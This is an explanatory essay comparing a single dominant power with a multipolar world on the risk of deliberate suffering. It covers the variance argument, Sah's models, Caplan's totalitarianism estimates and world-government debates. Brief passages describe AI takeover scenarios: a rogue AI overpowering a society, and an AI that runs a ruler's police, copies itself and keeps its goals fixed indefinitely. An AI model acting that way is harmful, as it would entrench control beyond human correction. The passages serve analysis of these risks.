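# Does one dominant power or a balance of many risk more deliberate suffering? The variance argument

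## The question and its terms

One power can hold final authority over a world, or several can divide it, with none able to overrule the rest. According to the variance argument, a world under a single dominant power is more likely to turn out extremely well or extremely badly, while a divided world is more likely to land somewhere in between. This claim is less settled for the narrower case of deliberate suffering, which someone inflicts on purpose through cruelty, punishment, persecution or coercion. Such suffering depends on who holds power, but also on whom they are fighting and whether their victims can escape.

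### One power or many

A single dominant power is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses the term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

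A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) that nobody else could thwart. A world government would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom also counts a world of many separate societies that have all come to accept the same values, since together they would act as one agency. A singleton does not have to be uniform inside, and could hold a wide variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

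A multipolar world is one in which several independent actors each hold lasting power and none can overrule the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, use "unipolar" and "multipolar" for futures shaped by one or several superintelligent AIs, but the words apply equally well to states. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a wide spectrum between the two, and most real arrangements fall somewhere along it. History has stayed near the multipolar end. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that even after the Cold War the United States never controlled the whole world, since North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty. Nobody has ever observed a global singleton, so the evidence about how one would behave has to come from single states, models and argument.

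### Suffering on purpose

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible causes of future suffering by whether anyone intends it. It calls suffering "agential" when an agent actively wants to bring it about. Its examples are sadism, hatred of an outgroup, vengeance, and threats made in war to force the other side to yield. "Deliberate suffering" is a plainer name for the same thing. The agent may want the suffering as an end, as a sadist does, or as a means, as secret police do when they torture one prisoner to frighten others.

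Baumann contrasts this with "incidental" suffering, a by-product of some other aim, and "natural" suffering, which no powerful agent causes. Factory farming causes incidental suffering, because farmers want cheap meat and the cheapest way of producing it makes animals miserable. Wild animals that starve or die of disease suffer naturally. A single institution can cause both deliberate and incidental suffering. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, classes most of the suffering under slavery as incidental, since slaveholders wanted labour and gave the victims no moral weight, but makes an exception for corporal punishment.

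A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", a definition DiGiovanni takes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Baumann's rough threshold is suffering that exceeds all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming today falls short of that, although it kills about 70 billion land animals a year. Scale is independent of intention. A torturer with one victim causes deliberate suffering on far too small a scale to be an s-risk, while factory farming on thousands of planets could be an s-risk that nobody intended.

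Most suffering today is not deliberate, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers a reason to treat deliberate suffering separately. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800 as technology improved, and if that continues, the state of the world will depend less and less on accident and more on what powerful agents want. Factory farming counts against this forecast, because technology there has greatly increased suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. But the values of the powerful can matter a great deal even if the forecast is only partly right.

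### The same average with different extremes

An example shows the quantities the variance argument depends on. Suppose that any ruler has a one in ten chance of being a cruel actor, someone who would use power to inflict suffering. A cruel actor who ruled the whole world would cause 100 units of suffering, and any other ruler would cause none.

Under a single ruler, there is a 90% chance of no suffering and a 10% chance of 100 units of suffering. Expected suffering is the sum of each outcome's suffering multiplied by its probability: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 units.

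A thousand rulers could instead divide the same world equally. Each would have the same one in ten chance of being cruel, and each cruel ruler would cause suffering in proportion to their territory. About a hundred would be cruel, and each of those would cause a tenth of a unit. Total suffering would almost always fall between 7 and 13 units, and its expected value would again be 10.

Variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. It is calculated by squaring each outcome's distance from the average and then averaging the squares. The variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900 for the single ruler and 0.9 for the thousand rulers.

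| | One ruler | A thousand rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 900 | 0.9 |
| Chance of 100 units | 10% | practically zero |
| Chance of no suffering at all | 90% | practically zero |
| Share of expected suffering in the worst tenth of outcomes | 100% | about 12% |

The last row concerns the worst tail, the small set of possible outcomes with the most suffering. All the expected suffering lies in that tail when there is one ruler, but it is spread almost evenly across all possible outcomes when there are a thousand.

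This example depends largely on two assumptions, both open to challenge. The first is that the rulers' values are independent, so one ruler's cruelty does not make another's more likely. The second is that harm grows in exact proportion to power.

### The variance argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rulers differ in their values, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which of them will be humane and which cruel.
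2. In a singleton, one ruler's values decide how the whole world fares.
3. In a multipolar world, each ruler's values decide only a part, and in the total the humane and the cruel partly cancel.
4. A singleton therefore makes both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely than a multipolar world does.

Bostrom states the core of the variance argument when he says of a singleton that turns bad, "All the eggs are in one basket." Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one such AI, there is a 10% chance that it is on humanity's side, but in a very large population, close to 10% will be. They think humanity would have a better chance of surviving in the second case, because it would be sure of some advocates. When the concern is deliberate suffering, however, the same arithmetic also implies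 that a large number of rulers is sure to include some cruel ones as well as some good ones.

The claim that one ruler's values decide everything fits a dictator or a machine better than it fits a world parliament. A parliament has many members, so much of the averaging that happens between states in a multipolar world could happen inside it. Conversely, if every ruler in a divided world holds the same values, nothing cancels, however many rulers there are. Cancelling also applies only to totals, since a humane government on one continent does not, merely by being humane, help a prisoner being tortured on another.

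People often confuse whether dividing power makes the very worst outcomes less likely with whether it lowers expected suffering. In the example, division almost eliminates the chance of the 100-unit catastrophe but leaves expected suffering unchanged. If rivalry among the thousand rulers adds 5 units of suffering through wars and reprisals, the divided world has higher expected suffering, 15 against 10, but is still far less likely to reach the extreme. If instead a cruel ruler of the whole world would cause 300 units, because nobody is left outside to take in refugees or intervene, expected suffering under one ruler rises to 30, and division lowers both expected suffering and the chance of the worst outcome.

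So the variance argument alone bears only on the question about extremes. Showing that division also lowers expected suffering requires a further mechanism. Bostrom lists several that work between states and would be missing in a bad singleton, among them emigration, foreign intervention and the example of better societies nearby. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge multipolar outcomes safer in expectation, but they too rely on more than averaging, because they expect weaker parties to gain influence through coalitions. They accept that long-lasting conflict could reverse their conclusion.

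### How much the worst outcomes weigh

Some people care about extremes for their own sake. They would choose 10 units of suffering for sure over a one in ten chance of 100, and they consider high variance bad even when the average stays the same. Others want only to minimize expected suffering, so they would be indifferent between the two worlds in the table. They have reason to focus on the worst outcomes only if those outcomes make up most of the expected suffering and some change could reduce that part without adding as much elsewhere.

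Baumann (2020), in a survey of arguments about prioritising s-risks, explains the reasoning behind this focus with three possible futures. One has no severe suffering, one has about as much as today, and one has suffering on an astronomical scale. If the gap between the second and the third is vastly larger than the gap between the first and the second, then preventing the third takes priority, even after allowing for its lower probability. DiGiovanni gives two reasons to doubt that such futures are probable enough to matter: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have an incentive to shape the future toward goals other than more suffering.

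Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* examines how far the worst cases dominate. It measures the share of expected suffering that falls in the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of outcomes, and one possible test for dominance is whether the worst 1% holds more than half. Baumann thinks it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how far actors cooperate and the values of those in power. Multiplying such factors produces a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are moderate and a few are enormous. The share held by the worst outcomes then depends on the distribution's spread, σ, whose true value is unknown. The worst 1% of outcomes holds about 9% of expected suffering if σ is 1, about 37% if σ is 2, and more than half only if σ exceeds roughly 2.3.

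Historical evidence is mixed on whether the worst cases account for most of the harm. Baumann notes that war deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few wars account for a large share of the deaths. Deliberate mass killing looks similar. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and the ten worst account for 68% of all the deaths. It is less clear that the gravest crimes do most of the total harm from crime. Even factory farming may not cause far more suffering than every other present-day source once fishing and insect farming are counted. All of this evidence is also about the past, and the range of possible futures could be wider or narrower. Baumann finds only moderate support for the idea that worst cases dominate, and recommends giving them a significant fraction of the available effort and the rest to other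 outcomes.

That seems about right, and it means that answering one of the two questions does not answer the other. A tail that accounts for much of the suffering can also contain many kinds of outcome. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with English vocabulary, where 135 words make up half of a standard collection of American texts. That is a tiny share of the dictionary, but still far more than a few words. A cruel singleton would belong in the worst tail, and so might a divided world at war, if its powers had the technology and the motive to torture on a vast scale.

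Writers on the subject hold four positions. The averaging view is that many rulers make outcomes less extreme. In the model in Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), centralization makes results more volatile without changing the average. Others fear that totalitarians would capture a world government and never lose it, which is why the economist Bryan Caplan, in *What the Future Holds* on Bet On It, calls movement toward world government the great political danger. A third view, by contrast, is that a single power would end arms races and wars, and with them much of the cruelty that conflict causes. The fourth is that dividing power creates more places where cruelty can occur, since fanatics who permanently held even 1% of a very large future could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

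## The averaging view: many rulers pull outcomes toward the middle

The formal version of the averaging view comes from the economist Raaj Sah, who was writing about societies that fare badly because incompetent leaders make mistakes. His reasoning also applies fairly well, though not perfectly, to cruel rulers, and much of the disagreement about whether divided power is safer is over its assumptions.

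### Fallible rulers

Sah calls anyone with significant authority over a society a "preceptor", including political leaders, elite bureaucrats and planners. A society is more centralized when fewer preceptors share the authority. All preceptors make mistakes, but some make more than others, and people can detect at most a little of this difference before they take office. Their combined performance largely determines how much "societal capital" (equipment, skills and so on) exists at the end of each period, and the next period starts with that capital.

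Sah then compares society to an investor who can give a fortune to one investment manager or divide it equally among many who act independently. The investor picks managers at random from a single pool. Each manager earns a random return, and abler managers are more likely to earn a high one. The amount of money a manager handles doesn't affect the odds. Under these assumptions, expected wealth at any future date is the same however many managers there are, but wealth is more volatile when there are few.

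Suppose the investor has 100 and any manager is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 50% in a year. A single manager will end the year with either 150 or 50. With two managers holding 50 each, the total reaches 150 only if both succeed and drops to 50 only if both fail, each with a probability of one in four. Otherwise one manager's gain offsets the other's loss and the investor still has 100. The average outcome is 100 whether there is one manager or two.

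The difference in volatility grows if managers vary widely in ability, as Sah suspects rulers do. It is largest between an absolute dictatorship and a system that spreads authority widely. Sah accepts that centralized societies can do very well, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung-hee's South Korea. But concentrated authority also produced Idi Amin's rule in Uganda. Sah assumes that centralized and decentralized societies perform equally well on average in order to isolate one effect of human error, and does not claim that they really do.

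One long-standing reply is that a single authority can coordinate better and gain from scale. Advocates of collective farming in the Soviet Union expected these gains to outweigh the loss of incentives. Sah accepts that such gains may exist, but points out that coordination causes delays and depends on communication, which is prone to error.

Sah also describes how volatility can lower the average. Some societies may have a threshold below which performance collapses, for example when a country loses its credit rating and cannot borrow affordably for years. If the investor in the example could never recover from a fall below 60, the risk of ruin in the first year would be 50% with one manager and 25% with two. One bad dictator can push a society below such a threshold within a few periods, leaving better successors to deal with the damage. Cruelty could work similarly if a few years of terror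 destroyed the courts and newspapers that would have restrained the next ruler.

The arithmetic works for any trait that affects results and is hard to detect in advance, so it applies to cruelty as well as incompetence. But unlike an incompetent ruler, who usually wants better results and may welcome correction, a cruel ruler has reason to resist it. Incompetence may also limit the harm a cruel ruler does.

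### When one person makes the appointments

Rulers also choose officials, and often their own successors. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, examine how this affects who ends up in office. In their model, managers are either good or bad at choosing other managers. A good manager picks a good one with probability q₁, and a bad manager picks a good one with a lower probability, q₂. Each organization has one boss, who appoints the entire next generation, including the next boss. An economy is more centralized if more of its managers work in large organizations.

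Suppose q₁ is 80%, q₂ is 20%, and there are two posts to fill. In the long run, half of all bosses are then good. If each post belongs to a separate organization, the two appointments are independent. Both bosses are good 25% of the time, both are bad 25% of the time, and one is good and the other bad 50% of the time.

If one boss fills both posts, a good boss picks two good managers 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a bad boss does so 4% of the time, for an average of 34%. The chance of two bad managers is also 34%. On average, half the managers are still good, but "all good" and "all bad" are both more likely than with separate bosses. The effect is much stronger with ten posts. The chance that all ten managers are good is about 5.4% under one boss, against 0.1% under ten separate bosses, and the chance that all ten are bad rises by the same amount.

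Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, centralization leaves the average number of good managers unchanged but raises the variance. The variance rises because one boss's appointees tend to resemble one another. If bad managers chose as well as good ones, this resemblance would disappear and centralization would make no difference.

Because each boss also picks the next boss, a good or bad appointment affects later ones. With the numbers above, a good boss has an 80% chance of a good successor. The chance that the boss is good falls to 68% after two rounds and 61% after three, and keeps falling toward 50%. If the first boss is bad, the chances of having a bad boss follow the same pattern. If instead q₁ were 99% and q₂ were 1%, the tenth successor would still have a 91% chance of being of the same type, good or bad, as the first boss.

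The variability in this model is over time. A centralized system passes through good and bad periods, which even out over a long enough history because both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. So even a singleton would get some averaging from the turnover of its rulers. It would get none if every ruler reliably chose a successor with the same values. That would be a form of lock-in, in which nobody can replace the ruling values anymore, and the first ruler's character would determine the outcome permanently.

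The model also applies inside a singleton, where the amount of averaging could depend on how the rulers are chosen. Members of a world parliament elected by separate electorates could differ a good deal from one another. Members of a ruling committee of the same size would differ much less if one leader had appointed them all, and a leader who liked brutal security chiefs would tend to get a brutal state.

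### A hundred rulers with a 1% chance each

On the averaging view, if n independent actors hold equal shares of power, the variance of the overall result is the variance for a single actor divided by n.

Penn State's statistics course text *Several Independent Random Variables* gives the proof. Each of the n actors has variance σ² and contributes 1/n of the total. Variance scales with the square of that share, so each actor adds σ²/n² to the variance. The terms for how pairs of actors vary together are zero because the actors are independent, so the n contributions add up to n × σ²/n² = σ²/n.

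The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the outcome. It falls with the square root of n, so it is a tenth as large with a hundred actors as with one.

Suppose each actor has a 1% chance of being cruel. Under one ruler, the share of the world's power in cruel hands is either 0% or 100%, with an average of 1%. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. With a hundred independent rulers, the average share is still 1%, but the variance drops to 0.000099 and the standard deviation to about 1 percentage point.

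| | One ruler | Ten rulers | A hundred rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of power in cruel hands | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody in power is cruel | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Chance that over a tenth of power is cruel | 1% | 0.4% | about 6 in a billion |
| Chance that all power is cruel | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

In the last column, there is about a 37% chance that none of the hundred rulers is cruel, and the same chance that exactly one is. The chance of two cruel rulers is about 18%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Cruel rulers would hold more than a tenth of power only if there were at least eleven of them, and the chance of that is far below one in a million.

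The philosopher Will MacAskill reasons the same way about present-day states in a 2026 interview that Robert Wiblin summarised. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, but it is unlikely that every member of a coalition of democracies would. MacAskill also thinks several countries writing an AI's constitution together would be less likely to produce an AI loyal only to one head of state.

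### The best outcomes become rarer too

Dividing power among many rulers makes a world run by exceptionally good people far less likely, just as it does a world run by someone like Amin. Suppose each actor also has a 1% chance of being exceptionally benevolent. With one ruler, there is a 1% chance that such a person governs everybody. With a hundred rulers, the chance that benevolent people hold even a tenth of the world's power is less than one in ten million.

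The best outcome for avoiding deliberate suffering is that nobody in power is cruel. The chance of that is 99% with one ruler but only 37% with a hundred. Dividing power among a hundred rulers therefore replaces a 1% chance that a cruel ruler holds all of it with a 63% chance that at least one cruel ruler holds a share. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is for a cruel ruler to hold all the power than a hundredth of it.

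*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) applies similar thinking to advanced AI and adds a benefit separate from averaging. If a single AI will control everything, its makers have to give it acceptable values on the first attempt. If many AIs of roughly equal power coexist, one badly made AI does not determine the outcome, and its makers can learn from the failure and do better with the next. On this view, if the early failures are survivable, a world of many AIs could improve over time, which would raise the average as well as narrow the spread.

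### Evidence from companies and funds

The basic mechanism does show up in organizations. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only executive on its board, or also held the other top titles. Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, and the evidence was strongest for founders. Further tests suggested that power caused the variability rather than the reverse.

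Power-sharing might not moderate outcomes if members of a group egg each other on. In some psychology experiments, groups settled on riskier or more extreme positions than their members held at the start. Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2010), in *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, compared American mutual funds run by single managers with those run by teams, which comes close to a literal test of Sah's investment analogy. The teams followed less extreme investment styles, concentrated less on particular industries and were less likely to have extreme results. The researchers concluded that differing opinions inside a team offset one another, and rejected the theory that groups shift toward extremes.

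These studies support the idea that sharing decisions moderates them, including inside a single organization. They are much weaker evidence about cruelty, because companies and funds face legal and market penalties for bad decisions, and nobody in them has the power of a state. Evidence about states is more relevant. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that both the fastest- and the slowest-growing countries were more likely to be autocracies, though economic growth is also a poor measure of how a government treats its prisoners.

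### What the result assumes

The hundred-ruler calculation depends on five disputed assumptions: the actors hold equal shares of power, their values are independent, they come from the same pool of candidates as the single ruler would, harm is proportional to power, and the actors do not affect one another.

Equal shares are unrealistic because great powers dwarf small ones. When shares are unequal, the variance formula weights each ruler's variance by the square of its share. If one ruler holds half the world and fifty others hold 1% each, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, roughly the same as with four equal rulers. The chance that cruel rulers hold at least half of all power is also back to about 1%, because it depends almost entirely on whether the largest ruler is cruel.

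Independence matters even more, because rulers who share an ideology or a patron may turn cruel together. *The value of moral diversity*, a 2026 article by the research organisation Forethought, assumes that powerholders differ from each other about as much as two randomly selected people do. It concedes that this assumption is a serious problem for small groups, because people who seize power together probably come from similar backgrounds.

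This argument assumes that all rulers come from the same pool of candidates, but people might choose more carefully if only one post mattered. China's imperial bureaucracy, which lasted more than two thousand years, and the small civil services that ran Britain's colonies both rested partly on the hope that careful selection would put better people in power. If extra scrutiny cut the chance of a cruel world ruler from 1% to 0.1%, a single ruler would cause a tenth as much deliberate suffering on average as a hundred rulers chosen with less care. The chance of everyone living under a cruel ruler would still be one in a thousand, far higher than with a hundred independent rulers.

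Sah agrees that selection on merit beats bribery and nepotism but doubts that it can do so much. Once candidates understand a test, more of them pass through coaching than through ability. Selectors also cannot foresee which qualities a society will need, so a larger and more varied group of rulers is a form of insurance. Coaching seems an especially serious problem when screening for cruelty, which ambitious candidates have good reason to hide. The ways of gaining sole power, such as coups, may also select for ruthlessness.

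If harm is not proportional to power, the averages are no longer equal. Sah and Stiglitz argue that centralization lowers average output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raises it if each adds more. By the same reasoning, concentrating power increases expected harm if harm grows faster than power, and reduces it if harm grows more slowly.

The last assumption is that actors do not interact, but powers trade, fight, threaten and police one another. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares a single rogue AI to a criminal, whom a mostly cooperative society can contain. Containment works if defence is at least about as strong as attack, but if attack is much stronger, one rogue AI could do immense damage or take over. Competition might also push every AI away from human values, because those that used resources to help people would fall behind those that did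 not. The average outcome would then get worse, and having many AIs would not help.

Forethought models how trade could have the opposite effect. Suppose one powerholder in 10,000 is deeply committed to the right values, one in 10,000 has rival aims, and the rest care little about distant parts of the universe. The committed few could then trade for those parts while giving up little in return. In this model, a single powerholder achieves on average 0.01% of the possible value, while 10,000 achieve about 43%. Adding more powerholders mainly reduces variance only beyond that point, as the average levels off near 50%.

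The conclusion changes again if one person could destroy everything. Forethought considers such a capability somewhat unlikely, and guesses that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million would use it. When these "destroyers" are included, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that, because each one raises the chance that someone destroys everything.

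## The fear that a world government would be captured by totalitarians

On the averaging view, a single world ruler is no more likely to be cruel than any other ruler. Many opponents of world government worry more about how anyone would remove a cruel ruler. Totalitarian states have so far had neighbours that could defeat or outperform them, and a totalitarian world government would have none.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

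Immanuel Kant raised an early form of this objection in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He concedes that independent states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but still prefers this to merging them under one superior power. He argues that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become "a soulless despotism" that stifles the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy.

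In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Fang explains that Kant called a government despotic when the same people make and execute the laws, so that the rulers' private will replaces public law. Such a government need not torture anyone. Kant described a paternalistic state, which decides for its subjects how they should be happy, as the greatest despotism imaginable.

Scholars disagree about what Kant was objecting to. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only the violent creation of a world state, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang argues that Kant thought any world state would be in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary one, however it began. On this reading, citizens would lose interest in public affairs so remote from their lives and would stop criticising the government. The rulers would also have no foreign rivals. Kant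 believed the danger of war restrains despots, because a state needs wealth to be strong and people produce little wealth without some freedom.

On Fang's reading, Kant's argument is close to the modern one. The one large difference is that Kant expected the despotism to collapse, whereas modern critics fear that it would last.

### What totalitarian regimes want

The fullest modern version of this fear is Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes by their goal of remaking human nature, so that ordinary people with selfish concerns become willing servants of their rulers. He borrows a list of typical features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology covering all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the armed forces and communications,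 and a centrally commanded economy.

A totalitarian regime wants to change people radically, and it uses terror because most of them do not want to change that way. It threatens them with harsh punishment, and makes the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale. Some people could not comply even if they wanted to. An aristocrat, for example, cannot acquire working-class parents. The regime builds special prisons for these people or kills them. Caplan thinks these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to change people. They inflicted suffering deliberately, as a means to that end. Ordinary authoritarian governments have less ambitious goals, and many provide reasonable levels of prosperity.

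Caplan puts the civilian death toll at about 20 million for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China. Not all of these deaths were clearly deliberate. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to transform the Chinese economy, accounts for 30 million of the Chinese deaths, mostly through starvation that was arguably a by-product of the policy.

### Why the worst regimes ended

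All three regimes were short-lived by historical standards, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies defeated it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler might well have ruled for life.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes softened only under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping gained power after Mao's death in 1976, allowed people to resume fairly normal lives and moved the country toward a market economy.

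Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems no longer worked. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. More determined colleagues could have stopped the reformers, for instance by considering only hard-liners for Gorbachev's post or by having Deng killed.

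The leaders lost their conviction largely because they could see the outside world. People in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to travel and see this. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind in technology and wealth until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state among freer ones therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to doubt and becoming weak.

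This explanation fits the cases, but there are very few. Caplan counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation, because the events were closely connected. North Korea is an awkward case, since the Kim family has passed down power twice with a far richer South Korea next door. The country has isolated itself, as a regime should under Caplan's theory, but its neighbours have not yet overwhelmed it.

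### Without an outside world

A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. No foreign army could defeat it, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. It could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid only the changes that threaten us".

A world divided among a few totalitarian states could be almost as stable as a totalitarian world government. Caplan takes this case from George Orwell's *1984*, in which three such powers fight a perpetual war. None of them makes the others look bad, and each has a foreign enemy to keep its followers fervent. The danger to the rulers would be secession, because each new country might liberalize. Several powers therefore offer little protection unless they differ from one another.

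A totalitarian world government would still face the problem of succession, which new technology could help to solve. Caplan expects better surveillance to help little, because regimes have kept whole nations in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to them is secret sceptics inside the party. A regime could use brain scans to expose these sceptics before promoting them, and genetic tests to exclude people predisposed to independent thought. A more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens or use psychiatric drugs to make people docile. Life extension would delay succession by keeping the leader alive longer.

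Technology has also helped opponents of totalitarian regimes. People behind the Iron Curtain, for example, used photocopiers and fax machines to organize. And some inventions that would make a regime last longer could also make it less violent. If drugs or genetic engineering produced a population that wanted to obey, the rulers could achieve their aims without extreme brutality, much as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. That would still be a terrible outcome, but it might involve far less suffering than a permanent version of Stalin's terror.

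### Caplan's odds

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years, though his estimate varies depending on what else happens.

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition specified | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
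| The same technology arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan calls these figures guesswork, and they are not based on a model or data set. He gives them because explicit numbers make disagreements clear and make people update their views consistently when new evidence arrives. A world totalitarian government requires the number of countries to fall to one, so nearly all of the 5% has to come from that case. The figures therefore imply a chance of about one in five that the world unites politically (0.2 × 25% = 5%).

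They also imply that three out of four unified worlds would avoid the disaster. Unification is still dangerous on this view because it makes the disaster 250 times as likely as in a world that keeps all its countries. In August 2008, Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking it too seriously.

### Somin's three dangers

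The law professor Ilya Somin supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, but he reaches a similar conclusion. *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) describes three dangers, each graver but less likely than the one before. A world government would impose uniform policies on very different peoples and end the competition that pushes states to govern better. It would leave people nowhere to emigrate to. And it could become a dictatorship or, at worst, a totalitarian state.

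Somin expects a world government to begin as some kind of democracy, but thinks that even a small annual risk of dictatorship becomes serious over time. Somin supposes a risk of 1% a year and concludes that the chance of dictatorship within a century is 37%. That is the chance of avoiding it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is 63%, which makes the argument stronger.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Somin thinks the true risk could be higher in a world where most people have little or no experience of stable democracy and voters would know even less about their government than they do now. Somin guesses that the probability of totalitarianism, a more extreme outcome than dictatorship, is far below 50% within a century or two of unification. The Cato Institute published an updated version of the essay, which keeps both the conclusion and the arithmetical error.

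### Multiplying the steps

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, divides the danger into three stages. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, then dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. The first stage is easy to imagine, since about half of the world's countries are autocracies of some kind. The second has no precedent. The Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people, the British Empire about 25%, and communist governments roughly a third in the mid-1980s.

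The overview differs most from Caplan on entrenchment, where it gives AI the central role. A ruler could put an AI system in charge of the army and police and instruct it to keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death. The system could copy itself and use error-correcting software to keep its goals constant, so there would be no successor to lose faith. The overview also gives surveillance more weight than Caplan does, because surveillance could detect resistance before it became organized.

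The overview then estimates the risk over roughly the next century:

1. There is a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible.
2. If so, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it for that purpose.
3. If they try, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%. The result is small because each step rules out most of the remaining cases. Out of 10,000 possible futures, 2,500 have the technology, 625 of those also have someone who tries to use it, and about 31 of those end in permanent rule.

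The method is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. It goes wrong when people estimate each step separately, because the steps often make one another more likely. A technology that made permanent rule possible would probably lead more leaders to seek it, and the strengths that let a regime try would also help it succeed. Ignoring these links makes the product too small. Adding more steps can also make it too small, because few people give any step a probability close to 100%, and even ten steps at 80% each multiply to only about 11%.

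Errors in the three probabilities above also compound. If the true values are all twice as high, the risk is 2.5%, and if they are all half as high, it is 0.04%. An earlier version of the calculation used slightly different steps, with probabilities of 10%, 3% and 1%, and gave about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours revised the article after receiving feedback, and the current result is about a hundred times higher. Neither set of numbers looks absurd, so the answer is probably uncertain by at least a factor of a hundred.

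The earlier figure relies partly on 80,000 Hours' expectation that other countries would resist any totalitarian superpower. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, the psychologist David Althaus questions this, pointing out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control the whole future, but thinks the chance that one permanently controls a significant part of it, and causes astronomical suffering there, may exceed 1%.

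The 0.3% and Caplan's 5% cover different periods. If the same 0.3% risk recurred independently in each of the next ten centuries, the total would be about 3%, which is closer to Caplan's figure. The definitions also differ, since Caplan requires a regime to last a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours means indefinite rule. In an older version of its page, 80,000 Hours put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5%, reasoning that most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually.

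### Could a constitution prevent capture?

Defenders of world government reply that good design could make capture unlikely. Few of them want an all-powerful ruler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern proponents generally favour gradual reforms leading to a peaceful federation or a "cosmopolitan democracy" rather than dismantling states wholesale. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might even protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answers that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that if it later became totalitarian, there would be no free countries left outside it.

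Part of the constitutional case comes from Kant, who claims in the *First Supplement* that even "a race of devils" could organize a state, if they were intelligent, by arranging their selfish aims so that each checks the others. But in Fang's account, Kant did not think formal checks were enough, because representatives can fail to supervise the government or abuse their own power if the public stops paying attention.

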